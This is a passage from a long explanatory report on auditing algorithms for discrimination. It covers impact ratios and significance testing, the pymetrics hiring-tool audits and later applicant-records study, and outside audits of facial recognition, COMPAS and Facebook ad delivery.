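z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is 1.96 or more, or −1.96 or less, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. In their analysis of pymetrics' records, Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant.

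In an invented example, a tool selects 50% of one group and 35% of another group of equal size, so p is 0.425 and the impact ratio is 0.70 regardless of group size. With 50 people in each group (leaving the second group's 17.5 selections unrounded), z is 0.15 ÷ 0.099, or about 1.5. With 500 in each group, z is 0.15 ÷ 0.031, or about 4.8. If a tool fails only when the ratio is low and the difference is statistically significant, this one passes at the small employer and fails at the large one. The verdict changes at about 84 people per group.

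Without the significance test, chance can decide the verdict. If the true selection rate is 50% for both groups and each has 50 members, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about a quarter of the time. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, with groups of the same size, the ratio will be 0.8 or higher more than a quarter of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical study, found that both kinds of error were common.

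The full guidelines allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold. A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may amount to adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. With 10,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 48% give a z of about 2.8, which is statistically significant, but few people would call a ratio of 0.96 a practical problem.

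*AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of discrimination tests for AI agents, reports 34 impact ratios, one of which fell below 0.8. That ratio came from a hiring test in which a model called Sonnet selected 50.0% of candidates with names suggesting white men and 64.6% of those with names suggesting Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The result also passed a separate statistical test, so it probably wasn't due to chance alone. But the test used only 24 made-up profiles, and the researchers treated the ratio as a screening statistic, not as a finding about a system in use.

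A non-significant gap isn't evidence of fairness either. In the example with 50 people per group, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from 4 percentage points in favour of the second group to 34 points against it. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, therefore propose verdicts of Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information. The auditor assumes that the gap exceeds an agreed tolerance, and awards a pass only if there is enough data to reject that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on the company, so a small sample no longer helps it.

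This matters most for combinations of characteristics, because each combination contains fewer people. Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), describes a "no-power zone" in which a group is too small for an auditor to detect a disparity of a given size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), a paper included in the thesis, replaces the fixed threshold with a conventional significance test for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones.

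A fixed percentage is a poor substitute for a statistical test. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 180 of them, or 1.8%, belong to one group. That group falls below the 2% threshold in Lam and colleagues' criteria. But if the tool recommends 35% of that group and 50% of another group of 5,000, z is about 4.0, which is strong evidence of a real gap.

### Reference population

The pymetrics auditors recognised that a model could pass the fairness test on a reference set of people who had previously played the company's assessment games and still fail it on real applicants.

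Suppose a model favours quick reactions, so it recommends 60% of people under 40 and 30% of older people, regardless of race. In the reference set, half the Black members and half the white members are under 40, so both groups have a selection rate of 45% and the ratio is 1.0. Among the applicants for a real job, however, 80% of white applicants but only 30% of Black applicants are under 40. The selection rates become 54% and 39%, and the ratio falls to 0.72, even though the model hasn't changed.

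A bigger reference set, or one with equal numbers from each racial group, as in pymetrics' bias group, would make the estimates more precise, but they would still describe the reference set rather than the applicants. To rely on the result, an auditor needs some reason to think the reference set resembles the applicants in whatever ways affect their scores. This can be hard to establish when the model uses dozens of gameplay features.

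The guidelines let the agencies consider how a procedure performed over a longer period, or in similar circumstances elsewhere, when an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable. The agencies may also discount a low ratio if special recruiting has made the minority or female applicants unusual for their group. In both cases someone has to judge which population is relevant, and an audit contract can settle that question before the auditors see any data. One such choice, tested in the next set of pymetrics results, is to combine applicants for many different jobs.

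### The case for fixing the terms first

Letting auditors choose the terms as they go would give them the same power over the verdict as setting the terms in advance. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares this danger to "p-hacking", in which researchers try one analysis after another until something looks significant. Researchers who p-hack nearly always want a positive result, but in a fairness audit, the company may want to find no disparity and a critic may want to find one.

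To demonstrate this, Meding and Hagendorff invented 100 people and assigned each 1,000 random characteristics, with no bias built in. People with some characteristics still appeared to receive worse treatment. They also trained a model on real data from a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care patients would use, and applied 12 fairness metrics. Four metrics indicated bias against white people and eight against Black people, so anyone free to pick a metric afterwards could have reported either result.

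The number of comparisons also affects the verdict. If an auditor tests 20 independent groups that a system treats identically, at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but the correction is also a choice. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 of 772 pymetrics positions (17.6%) before correcting, and in 10.6% afterwards. They used the corrected figure for their main results, but argued that the uncorrected one might matter just as much in enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

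Correcting for multiple tests can also help a company pass an audit. In the medical data, one measure showed a racial gap of 12.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After Meding and Hagendorff corrected for testing all 134 characteristics in the dataset, the interval included zero. A company could make a real disparity harder to establish by persuading its auditors to test many irrelevant groups.

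Even the formula for statistical error can decide the result. Huang and Hooker examined quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for "proxy discrimination", where a factor in the price stands in for race. The standard formula flagged none of the insurers. Using their corrected formula, they found a significant effect at all 34, and at 16 the effect was also large enough to count. Every insurer failed a different criterion, which required people with comparable risk to pay the same. Because the data described postcodes rather than individual customers, Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a ruling on any one company.

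Agreeing on the criterion, groups and methods beforehand prevents this kind of search. A company that has promised a ratio of 0.8 can't switch to another measure after getting 0.7, and an auditor who finds 0.85 can't search for one the algorithm fails. Meding and Hagendorff recommend that researchers choose and justify their groups and metric in advance, and ideally register the plan before collecting data. The pymetrics work plan did part of this by binding the company to a public standard and defining what would count as failure.

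### The case against

Fixing the terms in a contract stops a company from searching for a favorable metric after the audit starts, but not before. A company can privately compute a dozen metrics on its own system, then offer to be judged by one that it meets, and nobody reading the contract would know. pymetrics had no need to search, because its criterion came from federal guidelines older than the company. But it was already testing every model against the four-fifths rule before release, so it had good reason to expect to pass on that criterion.

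Financial auditing largely avoids this problem because the company being audited doesn't write the standard. Brookings notes that accounting standards limit the choices in an audit, while algorithm auditors have no equivalent standards. They may examine one model or a random sample, and may run their own statistics or accept the company's. The argument for settling these choices in advance is strong, but it doesn't show that the company should help make them.

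A fixed criterion can also outlive its justification, as the four-fifths rule may if the EEOC completes its planned rescission of the guidelines.

Auditors can base their main verdict on terms fixed in advance and still report other findings. Meding and Hagendorff see value in unplanned comparisons between groups, provided that researchers label them as exploratory and adjust for the number of tests. They are warier of reporting every available metric, since the results may contradict one another, but acknowledge that a full list can reveal moral assumptions that are hidden when only one number is reported. Auditors can also publish the counts behind their ratios. In the invented example of race and sex, readers with the four cell counts could calculate the 0.67 themselves.

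## What did records of real applicants later show about pymetrics?

The Northeastern auditors tested pymetrics' software before release and did not examine how it treated real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did so in an analysis published in May 2026, using records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. The records included each applicant's gameplay and scores and, for about 40% of applicants, self-reported race.

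The pooled records pass the four-fifths rule, but among individual positions with enough data, about one in ten show adverse impact on Black applicants and about one in twenty on Asian applicants.

### The terms of access

pymetrics supplied the records voluntarily, under an agreement that the researchers published as an appendix to their paper. Some of it closely follows the 2020 audit contract, including the 30-day review before publication, the removal of confidential information and the company's right to have its repairs recorded alongside negative findings. The company could also delay publication by up to 30 more days to file a patent application, but it could not edit, restrict or veto the research.

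pymetrics did have other kinds of leverage. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the university would then have had to stop using the data. The researchers could not pass the records on, and had to delete them within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Their access ran out on December 31, 2025. They have published their code, but anyone who wants to repeat the analysis would need to get the data from the company.

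The agreement limited the researchers to an attached two-paragraph research programme. Its main subject was whether pymetrics' models tended to turn down the same people everywhere. The researchers found that 4% of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions received no recommendation, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. The programme also allowed "various group-level analyses", which covers the racial results, but it did not specify a fairness criterion, a list of groups or a standard for passing. pymetrics had also consented to the 2020 project, but that time it agreed to a particular test rather than a general subject.

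### Two ways of counting

The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics had done in its own publications and advised them to do. They tested all the positions together, then each one separately, looking for a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of group's applications going to those positions |
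|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |

The researchers calculated the percentages of positions using only those where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. The figure for Black applicants is therefore 82 out of 772 of the 1,746 positions. The other 974 had too little data to test, so their exclusion does not mean they passed.

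The correction for multiple tests is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, or about four of the 82. A false alarm here is a flagged position where the two groups' true selection rates are equal. The significance test doesn't check whether the true ratio is below 0.8, so a position with a true ratio of 0.85 could have an observed ratio of 0.78 by chance and be flagged, while one with a true ratio of 0.75 could be missed.

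The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or about 490 each, compared with about 90 per position across the whole dataset. This is why a tenth of the tested positions could account for a quarter of the applications. The difference is partly due to how the test works, since a disparity that is significant in a position with thousands of applicants may not be significant in one with 50.

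Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives 26% and 15% as the shares of Black and Asian applicants who applied to such positions, but these are shares of applications. The shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position are higher, at 30.7% and 18.5%. People who applied to these positions could still be recommended, so the 26% is not the share of Black applications that the software wrongly rejected. The researchers estimated that if each group had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations, equal to 7.45% of all their applications, and Asian applicants 29,320 more, equal to 3.75% of theirs.

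The study also covered combinations of race and sex, which the 2020 audit had excluded by agreement. By sex alone, only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men. But 56 positions, or 8.48% of those tested, showed adverse impact on Black women, and these positions received 43.84% of Black women's applications. Just over half of the Black women in the data had applied to at least one of them. Comparisons among many small groups need some caution because the highest selection rate is more likely to be high by chance, which lowers the other groups' ratios to it.

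### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, with 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Job B | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 45% | 45% | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, one for its effect on white applicants and the other for its effect on Black applicants, but the two groups' selection rates are exactly equal when the jobs are pooled.

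Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed the economist Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study. Bana gave a similar example about warehouse and finance jobs and said it was "roughly the pattern we found". The published counts only partly support this. If jobs like A and B were cancelling each other out, many positions should show adverse impact on white applicants, but only four do.

Dilution probably explains more. Suppose ten jobs have equal numbers of applicants, and the software recommends 58% of white applicants for each job. It recommends 56% of Black applicants for nine of the jobs and 30% for the tenth. The pooled ratio is 0.92, which passes comfortably, while the ratio for the tenth job is 0.52. No job favours Black applicants, but the nine jobs with small disparities outweigh the one with a large disparity.

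Pooling can also mislead when groups apply for different jobs. Suppose the software recommends 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants for job C, and 40% and 30% for job D, a ratio of 0.75 for each job. If 300 Black applicants choose C and 100 choose D, the software recommends 210 of the 400, or 52.5%. If 100 white applicants choose C and 300 choose D, it recommends 200 of the 400, or 50%. Black applicants appear to do better overall, although they do worse in each job. The study doesn't report whether Black applicants tended to choose positions with higher selection rates.

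When the researchers averaged the ratios across positions instead of pooling the applicants, the figure for Black applicants fell from 0.90 to 0.839. Part of the drop occurs because the benchmark changes from white applicants, who had the highest selection rate in the pooled data, to whichever group had the highest rate in each position. This change also lowers the figure for white applicants from 1 to an average of 0.962.

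Grouping positions by occupation also hides most of the failures. Across 48 computing and mathematical positions, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 16.7% of those positions showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only group whose combined ratios fell below the threshold, at 0.646 for Black applicants across just eight positions and 0.790 for Asian applicants across just ten.

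Bommasani and colleagues call the pooled approach an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the federal guidance, which was written to identify discrimination by a single employer. This seems right if the question is whether a particular employer has a problem. A pooled pass doesn't show that every position would pass, and an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can't defend itself by pointing to the vendor's other clients. Pooling is still useful where individual positions have too few applicants to test, as more than half of these did for Black applicants. It also shows the overall gap, with the software recommending Black applicants less often by 5.8 percentage points.

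### The company's own figures

pymetrics' researchers had already published an analysis of real applicants, covering 60 models built for 26 employers and about 400,000 people screened in 2019 and 2020. For the 52 models with enough Black applicants, they reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 between Black and white applicants, and concluded that building models to limit disparate impact worked.

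Bommasani and colleagues describe this analysis as reporting only aggregate results. The company calculated a ratio for each model, then published averages and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios roughly followed a bell curve with that spread, about one model in ten would fall below 0.8. Some of those low ratios might be due to chance in small samples, and the real distribution might not be bell-shaped. Even so, the company's reassuring average is compatible with the failure rate that the outside researchers found later.

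BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) describes a second pooled analysis, covering applicants from 2022, the final year of the study's records. To meet New York City's law on hiring tools, pymetrics ran the tests and BABL AI, an auditing firm, checked the evidence. The data combined many kinds of jobs at employers with a presence in the city, and the law's guidance appears to allow such pooling. The impact ratio was 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, close to the pooled figures from the longer period. BABL AI gave pymetrics a "pass" on every section but noted that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free".

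### Does the study contradict the 2020 audit?

The two projects measured different things.

| | 2020 audit | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Checks before release | Recommendations about real applicants |
| People | Past players who had answered a demographic survey, in equal numbers from each group | People who applied for each position and had reported their race |
| Coverage | Seven completed client projects, with full data for one | 1,746 positions using 555 models; 772 positions tested for Black applicants and 883 for Asian applicants |
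| Cut-off | 50th and 70th percentiles | 50th percentile |
| Failure | Impact ratio below 0.8 | Impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference |
| Combinations of race and sex | Excluded | Included |
| Period | Practices in summer 2020 | December 2018 to December 2022 |
| Customised models | Excluded from the conclusions | Not reported separately |

The auditors found that pymetrics' code applied the four-fifths rule as described, and that the model they studied met the rule on the reference group. The 2026 study contradicts neither finding, because the researchers didn't examine the code or the release checks.

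The study undermines an inference easily drawn from the audit, that a model which passed before release would also pass in use. Wilson and colleagues had relied on back-testing, which they did not audit, to catch models that failed on real applicants.

On their project website, Bommasani and colleagues link to the 2020 audit as an example of earlier research that found little adverse impact because it analyzed the vendor's data as a whole. That description better fits the company's own published analysis. The auditors had no outcomes for applicants to different jobs, so they could not have pooled them.

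The threshold and cut-off can't explain why models that had passed before release failed later. Both projects used a threshold of 0.8, and pymetrics' release check included the 50th percentile, the only cut-off in the study. The study also required statistical significance, which made it harder for a position to fail there than in the release check. Several other differences could explain the failures.

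The most obvious explanation is that the applicants differed from the reference group. If pymetrics calculated its percentiles from past players, about half of those players would have scored above the 50th percentile, but the software recommended 58.2% of real applicants in the average position. This suggests that past players did not fully represent the applicants, though it doesn't show that the racial disparity differed between the two groups.

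A related explanation is that pymetrics tested models, while the researchers tested positions. The 1,746 positions shared 555 models, or about three positions per model. A model could pass for a job in one city and fail for a similar job in another simply because different people applied.

Some models may also have passed only narrowly. Because pymetrics used the same reference group to guide its search for a model and to test the result, a chosen model could score 0.81 on that group but fall below 0.8 with slightly different applicants. The auditors published detailed results for only one project, so nobody outside the company knows how many models passed by a small margin.

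Customisation could also explain some of the failures, since the study doesn't separate customised models from standard ones. The audit's conclusions about the standard process would be largely unaffected if most of the 82 positions used customised models. But if few did, the standard process failed in practice more often than its release checks suggested.

The back-testing that pymetrics described, position by position on actual applicants, was very close to what the researchers did. These tests may have flagged many of the 82 positions and led the company to replace the models, in which case the records would include applications from before the fix. Or the tests may have missed the positions, or staff may not have run them. The study gives no results by year, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

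No one else can do this from the published data either. A researcher would need each failing model's impact ratio at release, its dates of use, its back-testing results and a record of any customisation. pymetrics should have much of this, including the pass rates on its release checklists.

### Limits of the study

Race is missing for 59.83% of applicants, the largest gap in the data. pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The two figures may be consistent, because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask their applicants for demographic information.

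The researchers expect that missing data led them to underestimate the total amount of adverse impact. This is reasonable for the number of people and positions affected, because they could not count applicants who hadn't reported their race or test positions where too few applicants had. It is less clear that the percentages are also underestimates. Employers that didn't allow the survey may have had fairer or less fair results than the others, and applicants who declined to answer may have scored differently from those who did.

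The study also applies an American rule to a worldwide set of applicants. More than half of the applicants have no recorded country, and only about 35% of the rest were in the United States. London was the most common city. Bana told Smith that some positions in earlier research were overseas and may not have been subject to US employment law. The same must be true of many positions in her study. A ratio below 0.8 indicates a disparity anywhere, but it has no official standing in London or Mumbai.

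The records don't show who would have done the job well. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted performance. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the central question in civil rights law about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An employer might be able to justify some of the disparities if pymetrics' games predicted performance well, but if they predicted it poorly, the employer was rejecting applicants, more from some groups than from others, for little benefit. Bana suggests that employers find out by letting a random sample of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they fare.

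The researchers also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served the employer equally well, because they did not see how the company developed its models or which alternatives it rejected. For this reason, and because they had no evidence on job performance, they do not conclude that any employer broke the law.

The study doesn't establish why the disparities arose. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people inflate balloons that may pop, and a friend pointed out to her that risk looks different to someone living at the poverty line. She also notes that pymetrics trained its models on employers' existing staff, who may not have been very diverse. Neither explanation has been tested on these records.

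What happened after the recommendation is also unknown. The researchers treat "not recommended" as rejection, because positions averaged 2,404 applications and recruiters could hardly have read them all. But some employers divided the recommended applicants into further tiers and might have considered only the top one. The study doesn't measure disparities at those higher cut-offs, where impact ratios are often lower.

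Finally, the results come from one vendor that used games. They may not apply to software that reads résumés or scores video interviews.

### Responses

pymetrics no longer operates as an independent company. Harver (2022), another hiring-software business, announced on August 11, 2022 that it had completed its purchase of the company, which it called "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments". When the study came out, Harver did not respond to a request for comment from *Fortune*, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

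Neither Harver nor the 2020 auditors appear to have published a reply to the study. Kathleen Creel, one of its authors, works at Northeastern, the university that carried out the audit. She and her co-authors thank Christo Wilson, who led the audit, for feedback, and Frida Polli, pymetrics' former chief executive, for help with the data. The acknowledgements don't indicate whether either of them agrees with the findings.

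## What can auditors find without the company's consent?

The researchers who studied pymetrics' applicants depended on the company for records. Auditors who work without a company's consent have to use what they can already access, such as a product on sale, a public record, an advertising account or a job application. They have found large disparities this way, and companies have fixed some of them. Explaining what caused a disparity is harder from outside, and showing that a system is fair is harder still.

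### Software on sale

In 2017 several companies sold software that classified people in photographs as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to see whether they worked equally well on lighter and darker skin. Existing collections of test photographs were of little use for this comparison. In one US government set, only 4.4% of the subjects were women with darker skin.

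The two researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They judged each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. They then submitted the photographs to the three services and calculated error rates.

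| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern in that set, where Microsoft's classifier made errors only on darker women, misclassifying 23.8% of them.

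The companies received the paper, with their names removed, in December 2017, and the researchers published the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions by then, and their error rates on darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates on darker women of 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests that naming companies in public put pressure on them, but it doesn't prove this, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos earlier and they may have been improving too.

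IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, while the outside retest measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

The improvements applied to the task the audit had measured. When NIST later tested a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, it found the large racial differences described earlier. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades for two years by then, but the companies acted during nationwide protests over race and policing, so it is hard to tell how much the audit influenced them.

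### Public records

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how reporters tested it for racial bias without Northpointe's help. They used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They matched pretrial scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked whether police had arrested each person for a new offence within two years. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

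ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that someone would reoffend. Its results for Black and white defendants were as follows.

| | No new arrest | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, low score | 990 | 532 |
| Black defendants, medium or high score | 805 | 1,369 |
| White defendants, low score | 1,139 | 461 |
| White defendants, medium or high score | 349 | 505 |

ProPublica found that, among people with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had received a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among people whom police did arrest again, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

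Northpointe reanalysed the data and, in its *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was biased. It argued for a standard called predictive parity, which compares the share of people with medium or high scores in each group who reoffended. Among defendants with such scores, police rearrested 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%), percentages that ProPublica had itself published.

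Both calculations are correct and use the same eight numbers. They support different conclusions because 51% of the Black defendants had a new arrest but only 39% of the white defendants did, which creates the conflict between criteria explained earlier. ProPublica had set a scope, just as a company negotiating an audit would, by choosing a criterion, two groups to compare, a county and a cut-off. The cut-off affected the size of the disparity. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants who didn't reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have been predicted to reoffend, instead of about twice as likely.

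Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending. If police in Broward County arrested Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, that bias would affect both calculations without being detectable from either.

The reporters published their data, which let other people find mistakes. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important one in the two-year files. ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom a consistent two-year rule would have excluded, which made reoffending look more common than it was. The extra reoffenders do not affect the 45% and 23% figures, which cover only people who did not reoffend. They do inflate the 63% and 59% figures that support Northpointe's case.

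The reporters could not explain the disparity. According to ProPublica, Northpointe told them the basics of its formula, including its use of education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

### Advertising accounts

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Facebook then decides who within that audience sees the ad. It considers how much advertisers are bidding and how interested it expects each person to be. When the US housing department sued over discrimination in 2019, Facebook said there was "no evidence" that this second step played a part.

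In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested Facebook's ad delivery as paying customers, spending just over $8,500. They ran sets of ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varied only the content. Any difference in who saw the ads had to come from Facebook's decisions.

Facebook told advertisers how many men and women had seen an ad but gave no breakdown by race. To infer race, the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded only white voters from one set of regions, including Raleigh, and only Black voters from another, including Charlotte, so they could tell viewers' race from the regions Facebook reported. For housing ads, they repeated the test with the races swapped, in case housing preferences differed between the regions.

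The auditors' ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was up to 90% male and 72% white. Their ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was up to 85% female, and their ads for taxi drivers reached one that was up to 75% Black. The audiences for their housing ads ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black.

Ali and colleagues also made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the "male" images to more men than it did the "female" ones, at about the same rates as the visible originals. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying images automatically. The researchers did not know how the classifier worked, and they could not say how Facebook delivered other people's job ads. They called the differences "skew", and described the skew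 in job and housing ads as potentially discriminatory in law.

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled with the Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivered housing ads. It later voluntarily extended the change to job and credit ads. Its new system compares each group's share of an ad's views with that group's share of all ad views among the people eligible to see that ad. If women account for 50% of all ad views among those people but 60% of the ad's views, the "variance" is 10%, and the system adjusts bids to reduce it. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the variance has to be 10% or less for 91.7% of ads when measured by sex and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. A reviewer checks the calculations using summary data from Meta.

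Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found several ways Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone. If 60 women and 40 men each see a job ad once, Meta could equalise the views by showing it again to 20 of those men, although no more men would learn about the job. It could also show the ad to 20 fewer women. Because the targets count ads regardless of size, Meta could also apply the system only to small advertisers and exclude the largest campaigns.

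The terms allowed these practices, but the researchers did not catch Meta engaging in them. To test the system in practice, they ran pairs of identical ads with and without it. The system reduced the variance, but ads run with it reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. The researchers' alternative, which split the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The official reviewer could not have noticed the problem, because Meta sends it no cost data. Imana and colleagues also had no access to Meta's internal data, but they were free to examine costs and could measure them with an ordinary advertiser's account.

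### Job applications

Auditors can also test employers from outside, using the résumé method described earlier. In the largest such study of US companies, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large firms. They assigned names at random, so that applicants with distinctively Black and distinctively white names were otherwise alike on average.

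Employers contacted the applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. The gap varied widely among firms, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. The economists identified 23 individual companies as discriminating, using a method that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Few cooperative audits could compare employers this well, since 108 companies would have to agree to take part.

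However, the study measured only whether employers contacted the applicant. An application might pass through ranking software, a recruiter and a manager before anyone replies, and an outsider can't tell which of them turned it down. Firms with more centralised recruiting tended to have smaller racial gaps, which might mean that local managers' discretion contributes to the gaps, but a correlation across firms doesn't establish that.

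The method could also miss a biased algorithm. It detects different treatment of applicants who are alike except for their names, so software that ignores names would pass even if it rejected more real Black applicants because of some other characteristic. Fictitious applicants also cannot play pymetrics' games, and if researchers played for them, the scores would reflect the researchers' play. A résumé study of pymetrics' clients would probably have revealed little about the disparities in the company's records.

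### Eticas's case for going uninvited

The Eticas Foundation prefers to work with developers when it can. It defends adversarial auditing on the grounds that many organisations refuse to cooperate, few rules require them to, and some harms become visible only when a system affects people. Its guide is for journalists, charities and affected communities as well as researchers. Auditors following it first look for a lawful way to observe the system. They then identify who might be harmed and recruit partners from that group before choosing questions and methods.

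The guide covers four of the designs described earlier (code audits, scraping, sock puppets and crowdsourcing) and three others. In an experimental user audit, real people use the system as the auditor instructs. A comparative output audit compares a system's predictions with what happened, as ProPublica did, or with those of another system. An ethnographic audit relies on interviews, surveys and observation.

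Eticas used the last two on VioGén, the Spanish risk tool mentioned earlier, after the interior ministry failed to act on its requests for information and meetings. It compared risk scores with the public homicide record, and it hired a representative of a survivors' charity, the Ana Bella Foundation, to interview 31 women who had been through the system. Eticas reported that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection received it, and that officers raised the software's score in just 5% of cases. A list of homicide victims is good evidence of dangers that the software missed, but it can't show how often the software rated women as being in danger when they were not.

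Eticas acknowledges that scraping and fake accounts may trigger a platform's defences and produce results that no real user would see. It also acknowledges that volunteers who donate their data are seldom a representative sample, and that auditors can't tell from that data where a bias comes from. In Computer Weekly's *Eticas outlines approach to 'adversarial' algorithmic auditing*, Iliyana Nalbantova, a researcher at Eticas, says that an adversarial audit "raises flags" that should prompt a closer look.

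Companies have rarely taken that closer look. When Eticas reported that the prices of the ride-hailing apps Uber, Cabify and Bolt appeared to move together on some routes in Spain, Cabify denied any coordination and said the competition authority had confirmed in 2020 that there was none. When Eticas reported that YouTube's results showed migrants in a dehumanising way, YouTube replied that it banned hate speech, which was a different issue. Eticas usually contacts companies before an audit and mostly gets no answer. Its head of communications says no company has responded to a published audit by offering to show its code.

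Nalbantova also argues that an auditor's method matters more than its identity. But Eticas carried out the ride-hailing audit with the Taxi Project, which campaigns for taxi workers. Those workers compete with the apps, so the partners had a reason to look for some problems and not others, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

### What stays out of reach

Outside auditors often have to rely on small samples because they pay for every query or have to recruit every participant. For its audit of facial recognition in insurance, Eticas planned to compare 20 people with Down syndrome and 20 without. If the software were right about 90% of one group and 70% of the other, a standard significance test with 20 people in each group would detect that gap only about 36% of the time.

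The inputs may also differ from those in real use, so an audit can understate the problem as well as exaggerate it. Parliamentary portraits are posed and well lit, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

Outsiders often have to guess people's race or sex, and random mistakes in these guesses make disparities look smaller. If 10% of the people assigned to each of two groups belong to the other, a true gap of 20 percentage points will appear as 16.

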